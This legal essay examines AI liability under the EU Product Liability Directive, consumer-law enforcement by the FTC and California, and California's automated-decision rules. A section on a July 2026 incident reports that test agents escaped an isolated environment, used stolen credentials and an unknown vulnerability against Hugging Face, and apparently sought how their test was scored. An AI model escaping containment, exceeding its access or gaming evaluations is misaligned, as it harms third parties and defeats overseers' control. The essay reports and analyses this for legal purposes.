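A court's finding that a product was defective decides one claim for compensation. It does not establish a breach of the AI Act, and the court cannot impose the Act's fines. The finding may still help other claimants. Member states must publish final judgments of their appeal courts, and recital 30 of the Product Liability Directive, drawing on a case about pacemakers, allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Everyone using a given version of Aldwin's chatbot uses the same software,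 so one judgment could help thousands of claimants. Aldwin would argue that the chatbot behaves differently in each conversation.

### The new rules on defective products

The directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. Article 4 counts software as a product. Recital 13 of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), includes software that people use over the internet and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Aldwin's chatbot is therefore a product even though nobody installs it, and would still be one if Aldwin gave it away to attract customers. Open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt.

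A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Article 7 lists circumstances for the court to consider, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users, any ability to keep learning after release, and relevant product safety requirements. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. A notice telling users to consult a doctor would not make an otherwise defective chatbot safe, and Aldwin cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use. The maker of a kettle might argue that a defect appeared only after the sale, but Aldwin cannot if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, while it still controlled the software.

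Article 6 covers medically recognised damage to mental health, so Jonas's illness qualifies. But recital 13 excludes information from the meaning of "product", which makes his claim difficult. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a reader in Austria followed a newspaper's tip to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The columnist had mistakenly written that it should stay on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and the reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

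Aldwin will argue that its chatbot's answers are information too. Jonas can reply that he is complaining about software that repeatedly reinforces delusions, and that recital 32 keeps manufacturers liable when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over defects in a chatbot app but not over the ideas it expressed. Jonas has the better argument, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, responds to its user. A claim over a single wrong answer about a drug dose would be much closer to the horseradish case.

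Jonas has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but once he has shown enough facts to make his claim plausible, Article 9 requires Aldwin to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as that is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can also require Aldwin to compile scattered material that it holds.

Documents written under the code could become evidence in Jonas's case, which the code's signatories may not have expected. The safety chapter commits them to write a framework for managing risks and a report on each model, and to send both to the AI Office. The AI Act requires officials to keep these documents confidential, but Jonas is requesting them from Aldwin, which has its own copies. The report could show the judge that testers had seen the chatbot encourage delusions before its release. If Aldwin fails to disclose relevant evidence,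 the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the claimant shows that the product broke certain mandatory safety rules. Otherwise Jonas can rely on Article 10(4), which applies when proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity. He would have to show only that the defect and the causal link are likely, without explaining how the model works. Aldwin may rebut any of these presumptions, for example with medical evidence that Jonas had decided to stop taking his tablets before he mentioned them to the chatbot.

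### Are the duties on AI models "mandatory product safety requirements"?

Under Article 10(2)(b), the requirement must be mandatory, concern product safety, and be intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements are the easiest to fit into product liability law. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Act's conformity assessments as modelled on existing product safety legislation. Recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive gives as an example of a breach a product that cannot record its operation as the law requires, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to do this. But the Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements to December 2027 and, for some systems, August 2028, which also delays the help they would give injured people in court.

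Some mandatory rules protect against harm that the directive does not compensate. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act protects fundamental rights through the certification system that the EU built for health and safety. If Aldwin's ranking program rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin, she may be able to prove that Aldwin broke a binding rule on data quality, but recital 24 of the directive states that discrimination does not by itself trigger liability.

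The duties on general-purpose models fit least well. Article 55 is binding, and mitigating risks to public safety sounds like product safety. The main obstacle is that the article addresses systemic risks, which by definition can spread at scale. The code's own risk of "harmful manipulation" concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers, not one man's illness. Article 55 also applies to the model, while Jonas used a system built on it, but this difficulty is manageable. A model is software and can be a component of the chatbot, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the product. If the Lisbon travel agency's assistant, which runs on Aldwin's model, injured someone, the victim could sue both companies.

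| Rule | Does it bind Aldwin? | Would a breach create a presumption of defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people (Article 5) | Yes | Probably, because these bans concern significant harm to individuals |
| High-risk requirements, such as keeping logs | Not yet, and not for an ordinary chatbot | Yes, if the requirement guards against the injury in question |
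| Duty to mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | Yes | Doubtful for Jonas, and stronger for the victims of an attack that the model made possible |
| Copyright policy and documentation (Article 53) | Yes | No |
| Code of practice | Only through its own promise | No |

Jonas would therefore do better to plead Article 5. He would have to show that the chatbot used manipulative techniques or exploited his illness, though, and an overly agreeable chatbot may do neither. No court has yet decided any of these points. A judge in Munich can interpret the AI Act without waiting for the AI Office, because courts, unlike regulators, are not limited to one subject.

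### What signing the code is worth to Aldwin

Signing the code gives Aldwin little protection against Jonas. The directive has a defence for manufacturers whose product was defective because they complied with legal requirements, but recital 49 limits it to cases where compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect. No law required Aldwin to build a chatbot that agrees with delusions, and the code isn't a legal requirement. Evidence that Aldwin followed the code may help the court judge what level of safety the public can expect, since the code shows what most large developers do, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot reached that level.

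Following the code helps Aldwin more if Jonas also sues under ordinary German tort law, where liability depends on fault, whereas the directive can make even a careful company liable. In the tort claim, Aldwin can argue that it took reasonable care by following a practice the Commission judged adequate.

Breaking the code wouldn't trigger the presumption, but it would hurt Aldwin's case. If Aldwin promised to monitor the chatbot after release and didn't, Jonas can use the records, or the lack of them, to show that a defect is likely. Aldwin would also find it harder to claim that nobody could have discovered the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what Aldwin knew, and the tests in the code are part of that knowledge.

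Consumer law can give legal force to a company's promise to follow a safety code. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided that this is likely to affect their decisions. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is always unfair. So if Aldwin's website says that it follows "the EU's AI safety code", a consumer authority could act over a broken commitment, and it would have to interpret a code that the AI Office supervises. However, many of the code's commitments let the company judge what is appropriate, and those would be hard to call verifiable.

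### Where the directive already applies

The directive takes effect between private parties only through national laws, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Its original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old directive, from 1985, continued to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Neither directive covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the starting point to "after 8 December".

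Germany has passed a new product liability law that will cover apps, software and AI systems and let consumers claim for lost data (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a Bundestag vote on 8 October, and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the law had passed that week.

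Austria will miss the deadline. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky, who develops apps, thinks the directive matters more than the AI Act to small software firms. The directive also abolishes the €500 that claimants had to bear themselves when a product damaged their property.

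Other member states are in a similar position to Austria. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in June 2026 that many were making no progress and that the published drafts already differed in meaningful ways, although Article 3 forbids national rules stricter or milder than the directive's unless the directive allows them. Reed Smith has been tracking the laws of all 27 countries.

If Jonas lived in Graz, he could not rely on the directive against Aldwin. Current Austrian law defines a product as a tangible movable thing. Austrian judges must read that law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they need not contradict the law's wording. Jonas might instead have a claim against the Austrian state for the loss caused by its delay in implementing the directive.

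The release date also affects which rules apply. If Aldwin launched the chatbot in 2025, the old rules apply until a substantial modification turns it into a new product. Under recital 40, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can have that effect. Fixing a spelling mistake in the menu would not be enough, but replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one probably would be if it changed the risks in a way Aldwin's first assessment had not foreseen.

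### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left open

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, alongside the Product Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault under national law. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases judges would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, for example where the defendant had broken an AI Act duty meant to prevent the damage that occurred. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

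The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most to people whom the Product Liability Directive does not help. A user who loses €20,000 by following a chatbot's tax advice still depends on national contract and tort law. So does a company whose computers an AI agent damages, because the Product Liability Directive compensates only natural persons, and so does a patient who wants to sue the hospital that misused an AI system rather than the manufacturer. National law decides whether a breach of the AI Act counts as fault and who has to prove its effects. German law allows claims for the breach of a statute that protects individuals, so German courts will have to decide which articles of the AI Act do that. Courts in other member states may use other tests. Companies that complain about these differences have some reason to regret the loss of the proposal, though many of them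 opposed it. In the United States, some of the bills now before Congress would write liability rules into AI law itself.

### Consumer authorities and AI safety

Consumer authorities can also address AI safety by enforcing their own law. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent facts, and closed the case after the company promised better warnings. The authority needed no power over AI to do this, because it was examining whether consumers had received the information they needed.

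The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers in the United States. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify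 in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices, and whether the FTC stays within its mandate will depend on which ban it uses. In a deception case against a company that falsely promised to test its models in isolation, the FTC would only have to compare the promise with the facts. An unfairness case would require it to decide how much containment is enough, which is a question for an AI safety regulator. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC make a similar judgment about cybersecurity, accepting that careless data security can be an unfair practice. Three years later, in *LabMD v. FTC*, another appeals court struck down an order that required a company to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order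 was too vague to enforce. An order to test AI models "safely" would have the same weakness.

### The July 2026 break-in and California's suit

California went further than the FTC after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, run as autonomous agents, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, and thought they were looking for answers to the test. But METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying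 to learn how the test was scored.

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

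One of the suit's two legal grounds is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public. The penalty is up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The word "unlawful" also lets a court treat the breach of almost any other statute as unfair competition. This makes the law broader than the *Meta* test, because the legislature itself invites courts to apply other laws.

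Public nuisance, the second ground, is interference with rights that a community shares, and a court can order the defendant to remove the nuisance. Lawyers once used this claim against blocked roads and foul smells. California courts have since used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up profits from the alleged violations.

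In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. The company also said that the incident had not affected customer data or its services. Pusateri's first point is a weak legal defence but a fair objection to making policy through a lawsuit. An order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge who will probably never supervise another AI lab would have to decide what counts as safe testing.

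General law applies before a product exists, which gives it an advantage here. The AI Act does not cover pre-market research, and the Product Liability Directive would not compensate Hugging Face because it is a company. California's AI safety statute, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not specify how to build a test environment. If a legislature has left that question open, an attorney general who can prove deception has a strong case under existing law, but the nuisance claim would require the court to supply the missing rule.

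### The FTC's comment on copyright

The FTC had approached the limits of its mandate before, when it answered a US Copyright Office consultation on AI in October 2023. It suggested that training an AI tool on protected works without the creator's consent, which may infringe copyright, could also be an unfair method of competition or an unfair or deceptive practice. It added that conduct which copyright law permits might still violate Section 5, for instance if large companies used exclusive licences for training data to strengthen their market power.

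The objection is that this question belonged to Congress and the courts, not the FTC. Congress wrote copyright law's fair use exception, which allows some copying without permission, and courts decide how far it goes. If a court holds that training is fair use and the FTC then calls the same copying unfair because the author did not consent, the FTC gives authors a right that Congress withheld. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court similarly refused to let the federal law on false designation of origin become a kind of "mutant copyright law".

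The objection is strong against a theory that rests only on missing consent, but weaker where the FTC has its own reason to act, such as a company lying to authors about how it will use their manuscripts or signing an exclusive deal that shuts out rivals. The FTC could act on either ground without a finding on fair use. The comment was also not binding, and it would have raised a problem of mandate only if the FTC had brought a case based on it. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found fair use in cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta, so an FTC case based on consent alone would now face nonbinding precedents against its first step.

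## The argument from competence

The objection to the FTC's copyright comment was that the question belonged to Congress and the courts. Critics of AI regulators raise the same objection about many other laws. Its general form, the argument from competence, has four steps:

1. A public body has only the powers that the law confers on it.
2. When it interprets a law outside its mandate, companies change their behaviour, even if the interpretation does not bind them.
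3. The legislature gave the job of interpreting that law to someone else.
4. The body should therefore leave the interpretation alone.

Suppose the AI Office published guidelines telling developers to keep flagged chats for a year, and added that the GDPR allows this. No article of the AI Act gives the office the power to decide what the GDPR allows. Aldwin would probably start keeping its flagged chats for a year anyway, because the office can fine it. But the Irish data protection authority is responsible for judging storage periods, and it may think ninety days is enough. On this argument, the office should have left out the sentence about the GDPR even if it was correct, because the sentence pre-empts the authority's decision.

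### The independence of data protection authorities

The argument is strongest for data protection. Article 8(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes compliance with data protection rules "subject to control by an independent authority", so Parliament and the Council could not have transferred this control to the AI Office by statute. The Charter also protects intellectual property and consumers, but it does not require an independent authority for either.

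The Court of Justice has enforced the independence requirement strictly. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), it ruled against state governments' oversight of the data protection authorities that supervised private companies, because the mere risk of political influence was enough to undermine their independence. In 2014, it held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early.

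*Schrems* (2015) is closest to the AI Office's position, because it concerned the Commission. In 2000 the Commission had decided that American companies in the "safe harbour" scheme protected Europeans' data adequately. When Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States, the Irish authority declined to investigate, partly because of that decision. The Court held that the authority had to be able to examine his complaint independently. It also struck down a provision restricting the authorities' powers, because the legislature had never allowed the Commission to restrict them.

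The AI Office is legally the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry, so the worry about political influence is reasonable. But Article 8(3) requires control by an independent authority without forbidding others to form a view. National courts apply the GDPR every day, the Commission assesses foreign data protection laws under it, and *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* allowed a competition authority to make an incidental finding on GDPR compliance.

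Article 8(3) therefore protects the authority's freedom to decide, but does not make it the only body that may interpret the GDPR. The AI Office would infringe that freedom if it fined Aldwin for deleting chats on the Irish authority's orders. A sentence in guidelines does not infringe it unless the office also treats the sentence as settling the matter.

### Conferred powers, influence and expertise

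Public bodies need a legal basis, but a statute can confer a power without stating it. In *Germany and Others v Commission* (1987), the Commission had the task of promoting cooperation between member states on social policy. It ordered member states to notify it of planned measures on workers from outside the Community and to consult with it. The Court accepted that a specific task includes the powers indispensable to carrying it out, so the Commission could demand notification. But the Court annulled the parts of the decision that covered migrants' cultural integration and the parts that aimed to make national measures conform to Community policy.

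The same reasoning applies to the AI Office's power to interpret copyright law. The Office has to enforce providers' duty to have a copyright policy, and it cannot do that without forming some view on rights reservations. But it would exceed its mandate if it used that task to declare, as a general matter, when training infringes copyright.

A body needs a legal basis for guidelines too. In *Fédération bancaire française v ACPR* (2021), French banks argued that the European Banking Authority had exceeded its powers by issuing guidelines on the design of retail banking products. The Court of Justice examined the complaint even though the guidelines were not binding, and found that the authority had stayed within its mandate.

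The claim about influence is largely true. If Aldwin has an annual turnover of €2 billion, the AI Office can fine it up to €60 million, while storing chats for a year costs little, so a sensible compliance officer will follow the guidelines. Aldwin would also struggle to have them annulled, since a company normally cannot ask the EU courts to annul a text without binding effects. It would have to challenge them through a national case in which they matter, as the French banks did, or ignore them and contest the fine.

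Influence alone doesn't show that a body has exceeded its powers, though. A speech, an answer to a journalist or even silence can also change what companies do. If the office told developers to track serious incidents and said nothing about storage, some would keep everything. It matters more whether the office attaches its own penalties to its reading of the other law. The office does this much less if its guidelines state how long a developer needs a record for the AI Act and refer the developer to its data protection authority on whether the GDPR permits keeping it that long.

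The claim that the legislature chose another interpreter is hardest to apply to copyright, where the interpreter is a court that rules only when someone sues. The legal division of tasks also does not always match expertise. The AI Office is better placed than a judge to test whether a crawler obeys robots.txt, and the Irish authority is better at weighing a user's privacy against a company's interests. Neither knows much about whether AI images are ruining the market for stock photographs, which can matter under copyright's three-step test. A court would hear economists on that point. Expertise is a good reason to consult someone, but the law determines each body's powers and duties, whatever its expertise.

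So the argument rarely justifies complete abstention, but it does justify a regulator in interpreting no more of the other law than its own task requires, which is roughly the necessity condition in *Meta*. How well this limit restrains regulators depends on enforcement, and no court enforced it in the best-documented dispute about an AI rule.

### California's rules on automated decisions

In California, a privacy regulator was accused of making AI policy. In November 2020 the state's voters approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the California Consumer Privacy Act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The agency gained the power to make rules in April 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025). The statute requires it to regulate people's rights to get information about companies' use of "automated decisionmaking technology" and to opt out of that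 use. The agency must also require risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits from companies whose use of personal information creates significant risk. Proposition 24 did not define automated decisionmaking technology or mention AI.

The CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) defined automated decision-making technology broadly, as any computing tool that used personal information to make or carry out decisions in place of people, or to "substantially facilitate" people's decisions. The formal draft of November 2024 also regulated the use of personal information to train AI, if the AI could be used for purposes such as generating deepfakes.

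In *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter dated 19 February, eighteen members of the California Legislature told the agency that neither Proposition 24 nor any other law gave it authority to regulate any AI. They also said the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and eliminate 98,000 jobs. The lead signer, Jacqui Irwin, later confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025).

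Alastair Mactaggart, the proponent of Proposition 24 and one of the agency's five board members, agreed with the critics. At the meeting of 4 April, transcribed in the CPPA's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Public Meeting* (2025), he said the agency was "trying to regulate AI through the back door of privacy" and predicted repeated lawsuits. He listed six likely challenges. Some concerned the agency's mandate, such as the claim that "behavioral advertising" appeared nowhere in the statute. Others were First Amendment claims that compulsory notices and risk assessments force companies to speak. He also feared that the rules would help those who wanted Congress to override California's privacy law altogether.

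The chair, Jennifer Urban, answered that the agency's lawyers had drafted the rules with these risks in mind. She added that the statute requires the agency to make rules on these subjects, a point the argument from competence tends to leave out. Deleting the part on automated decisions would have created a different legal risk, that of doing less than the mandate requires.

The board nevertheless told staff that day to narrow the definition, drop behavioural advertising from the rules and stop requiring risk assessments for training AI models, according to MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom also pressed the agency later in April. In a letter quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, he wrote that it could issue the required rules "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate".

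The next draft, released on 30 April, no longer contained the words "artificial intelligence", as Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) noted. The board approved it for comment by five votes to none. On 24 July it adopted the final rules by the same margin, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Mactaggart voted in favour, remarking that the board could always reevaluate the rules later.

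### What the agency gave up

The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) lists the changes section by section. These are the main losses for consumers and workers:

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Rules adopted in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that replace a human decision or substantially facilitate it | Those that replace or substantially replace it |
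| Significant decisions | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Only finance, housing, education, work and healthcare |
| Behavioural advertising | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out | No such duties |
| Profiling of workers, students and people in public places | Risk assessment, notice and opt-out, with exceptions | Risk assessment for some monitoring of workers and students, and in sensitive locations such as clinics |
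| Training on personal information | Risk assessment for AI and decision tools capable of listed uses; notice and opt-out for decision tools | Risk assessment if the company intends certain uses |
| Systems that identify or profile people by their bodies | Mandatory checks that they work and do not discriminate | No mandatory checks |

Replacing "facilitate" with "replace" mattered more for automated decisions than removing the words "artificial intelligence", which drew the headlines. Suppose an employer in Fresno uses Aldwin's program to rank job applicants, and a manager then decides whom to hire. Under the draft, the program could easily have counted as facilitating the decision. Under the adopted rules, the provisions on automated decisions don't apply to the employer if the manager knows how to interpret the scores, reviews them with other relevant information and has authority to depart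 from them. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that only 10 per cent of the businesses subject to the privacy law, or 5,233 firms, will have to comply with those provisions.

Consumer groups fear that employers will appoint managers who approve whatever the program suggests. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* cites a report that doctors working for the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. The agency replied to similar comments that a reviewer must analyse the output and spend the necessary time on it. A 1.2-second review would surely fall short of that requirement, but the agency would first have to find out about it, and applicants no longer receive a notice that might prompt them to complain.

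### Had the voters granted the wider power?

The CPPA never conceded that it lacked authority. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its responses to public comments in the Final Statement of Reasons, it pointed out that the statute does not limit the rules to "solely" automated decisions and expressly includes profiling. It also relied on its general power to adopt rules that further the statute's purposes. The agency said it deleted "artificial intelligence" to simplify implementation "at this time", and added that the rules still apply when AI processes personal information.

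The agency had the better case on the definition. Mactaggart told the board that the drafters of Proposition 24 had taken the wording from the GDPR, which restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and had left out "solely" to avoid a huge loophole. He now wished they had kept it. His regret is an argument for amending the law, but his account also shows that the text he wrote covers tools that assist a human.

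Jeffrey Worthe, another board member, asked how voters in 2020 could have meant the agency to regulate AI when hardly anyone was discussing it. CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, likewise argued that voters had no reason to expect a privacy agency to have general authority over AI. That is true of AI in general, but voters did approve rules on automated decisions, and a program that rejects job applicants stays within the statute's scope even if its maker calls it AI. The Legislature had also weakened its members' claim shortly before they made it, because since January 2025 the statute's definition of personal information has included AI systems capable of outputting such information.

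The critics had a stronger case on advertising and training. According to Mactaggart, the drafters deliberately let companies advertise to their own customers and gave consumers a right to stop the sale or sharing of their data. An opt-out from a shop's own targeted advertisements would have gone beyond what they chose. The opt-out from training was also doubtful, because the statute refers to the *use* of decision technology, and a company training a tool is not yet using it to make decisions about people. Risk assessments for training have a better basis in the duty to assess risky processing, which applies whatever the technology.

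The cost estimates are weak evidence about authority. The $3.5 billion covered the whole package, including annual cybersecurity audits that the statute expressly requires. In the final version, these audits account for 71 per cent of the estimated direct costs over ten years, and the rules on automated decisions for 9 per cent.

Supporters of the original draft also relied on the agency's mandate. In an open letter of 15 April, unions and privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), told the board that it had "proper democratic authority" and should use it. They accused business groups of telling the agency to defer to the Legislature while opposing the bills on automated decisions being considered there. If that is true, the business groups' legal argument may still be right, but it was not their reason for opposing the rules. Consumer Reports (2025)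 also considered the rules well within the agency's authority and regretted the narrower scope.

### A settlement without a ruling

The broad draft never became law, so no court could rule on it. The Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether state agencies have authority for their rules, approved only the narrower final version, in September 2025. The office is not a court, and no court is known to have decided how far the agency's power over automated decisions extends.

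The threat of litigation worked partly because it was credible. In 2024 a federal appeals court had upheld an injunction against the risk assessments in California's law on children's online safety because it found that they probably compelled speech. A company could have defeated the privacy rules on the same ground without any judge deciding whether the agency had exceeded its mandate. Years of litigation would have been costly for a small agency even if it won. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* also reports that the agency had lost two leaders whom observers saw as pro-consumer, its executive director and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting.

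No one can say how much each pressure contributed, and some of the changes may have been good policy. The board received more than 1,600 pages of comments, and its job was to listen to them. But the outcome is weak evidence of what the law allows. Companies gained narrower rules but no precedent to protect them, and the agency has said it may revisit the definition. A later board could restore the word "facilitate" and restart the same dispute.

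The European guarantee of independence would have made part of this harder. California's statute requires board members to remain free from external influence and not to take instructions, in words close to the GDPR's, but the officials who appoint them can remove them at will. A European government that put similar pressure on its data protection authority would risk a case like those against Germany and Hungary. The AI Office has no such protection because it belongs to the Commission, whose political leaders may legitimately tell it to soften its guidelines. Developers who think the office has exceeded its mandate can therefore lobby the commissioners as well as go to court, and lobbying usually costs less.

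## The argument from legal certainty

Unlike the California companies, which wanted a regulator to say less about AI, European developers often want one to say more. Suppose Aldwin's lawyers have read the AI Act and the GDPR and still can't tell the engineers how long to keep a flagged chat. They would like a single answer covering both laws from the AI Office, the body they already deal with. Lawyers usually present such a request as a matter of legal certainty.

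### What the principle requires

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law. The Court of Justice requires rules to be clear, precise and foreseeable in their effects, so that people can know their rights and duties and act accordingly. In *Heinrich* (2009), security staff at Vienna airport had made a passenger leave his plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. They relied on rules in an annex that the Commission had never published. The Court held that the annex could not bind him, because people must be able to read the rules they are expected to follow.

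A law can satisfy the principle of legal certainty without answering every question. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, the Court accepted that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to work out its consequences. The Court expects professionals to take particular care. Using words such as "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" therefore rarely breaches the principle. Developers that complain of legal uncertainty usually mean that working out their duties is slow and expensive, which may be a good objection to a policy but is seldom a ground for annulling a rule.

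Certainty is also different from simplicity, light regulation and immunity. A rule that AI must be "fair" is simple, but Aldwin would not know what to build. The threshold of 10^25 operations takes some effort to calculate, but a developer can tell which side of it a model falls on. A total ban on chatbots would be strict but perfectly clear, and a company may foresee a fine precisely and still have to pay it. Companies often want several of these things at once, but the argument from legal certainty supports only the demand for certainty.

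The argument is that several laws apply to the same AI product, and that developers are unsure what those laws require in combination. Guidance from the AI regulator would reduce the doubt, so the regulator should tell developers what the other laws require as well as its own.

### How much doubt comes from overlapping laws

Bogucki, Engler and colleagues at the Brussels think tank CEPS looked for such problems in *The AI Act and emerging EU digital acquis* (2022). They compared the Commission's proposal for the AI Act with 14 other EU laws, using desk research, interviews and an online workshop. They identified eight problem areas, including terms that didn't match those in existing laws and unclear rules on the lawful use of personal data. The final Act is consistent with some of their recommendations to the legislators. For example, it exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.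 Other questions stayed open, such as whether a system that is high-risk under the AI Act automatically needs an impact assessment under the GDPR.

Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) compared the adopted AI Act with the GDPR, four laws on data and online platforms, three on cybersecurity, and the EU's general framework for product rules in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study commissioned by the European Parliament's industry committee. They looked for overlaps, gaps and what their annex labels inconsistencies. An overlap is an identical or similar duty in both laws being compared. A gap is a subject that one of the laws should logically cover but neither does. An inconsistency is a set of duties that contradict each other or that together cost too much for the risk involved.

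The annex has 28 entries:

| Law compared with the AI Act | Overlaps | Gaps | Inconsistencies | Overlap and gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Digital Services Act | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Data Act (access to data from connected products) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Data Governance Act (data-sharing services) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digital Markets Act (the largest platforms) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
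| Cybersecurity laws and product framework | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **6** | **3** | **2** |

The entries differ greatly in weight, so the totals are only a rough guide. Still, most of them are overlaps, and an overlap mainly causes extra work. If Aldwin has to keep security records under both the GDPR and the AI Act, it knows that it has to keep both. The gaps better support the premise that overlapping laws leave developers unsure. Suppose Aldwin monitors its picture gallery because of the AI Act and finds an illegal image. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that knows of illegal content and leaves it online can lose its protection from liability. Graux and colleagues identify a gap here, because it is unclear whether knowledge gained by complying with the AI Act counts. Aldwin can avoid the problem by removing the image at once, but it can't be sure what happens if its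 monitoring flags ten thousand images and staff need a week to look at them.

The three inconsistencies all concern the GDPR, and they are less serious than that word suggests. One is over the use of sensitive data to find bias, and Article 4a has since removed most of it. Another is that breaking the AI Act weakens a company's claim to a legitimate interest under the GDPR. Graux and colleagues themselves call the two regimes distinct, and Aldwin can obey both.

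The remaining inconsistency is more serious. The GDPR centralises the supervision of cross-border cases while the AI Act divides it, so two bodies could investigate the same conduct and order different remedies. The AI Office can't resolve this by publishing its own reading of the GDPR, because that would only add another interpretation.

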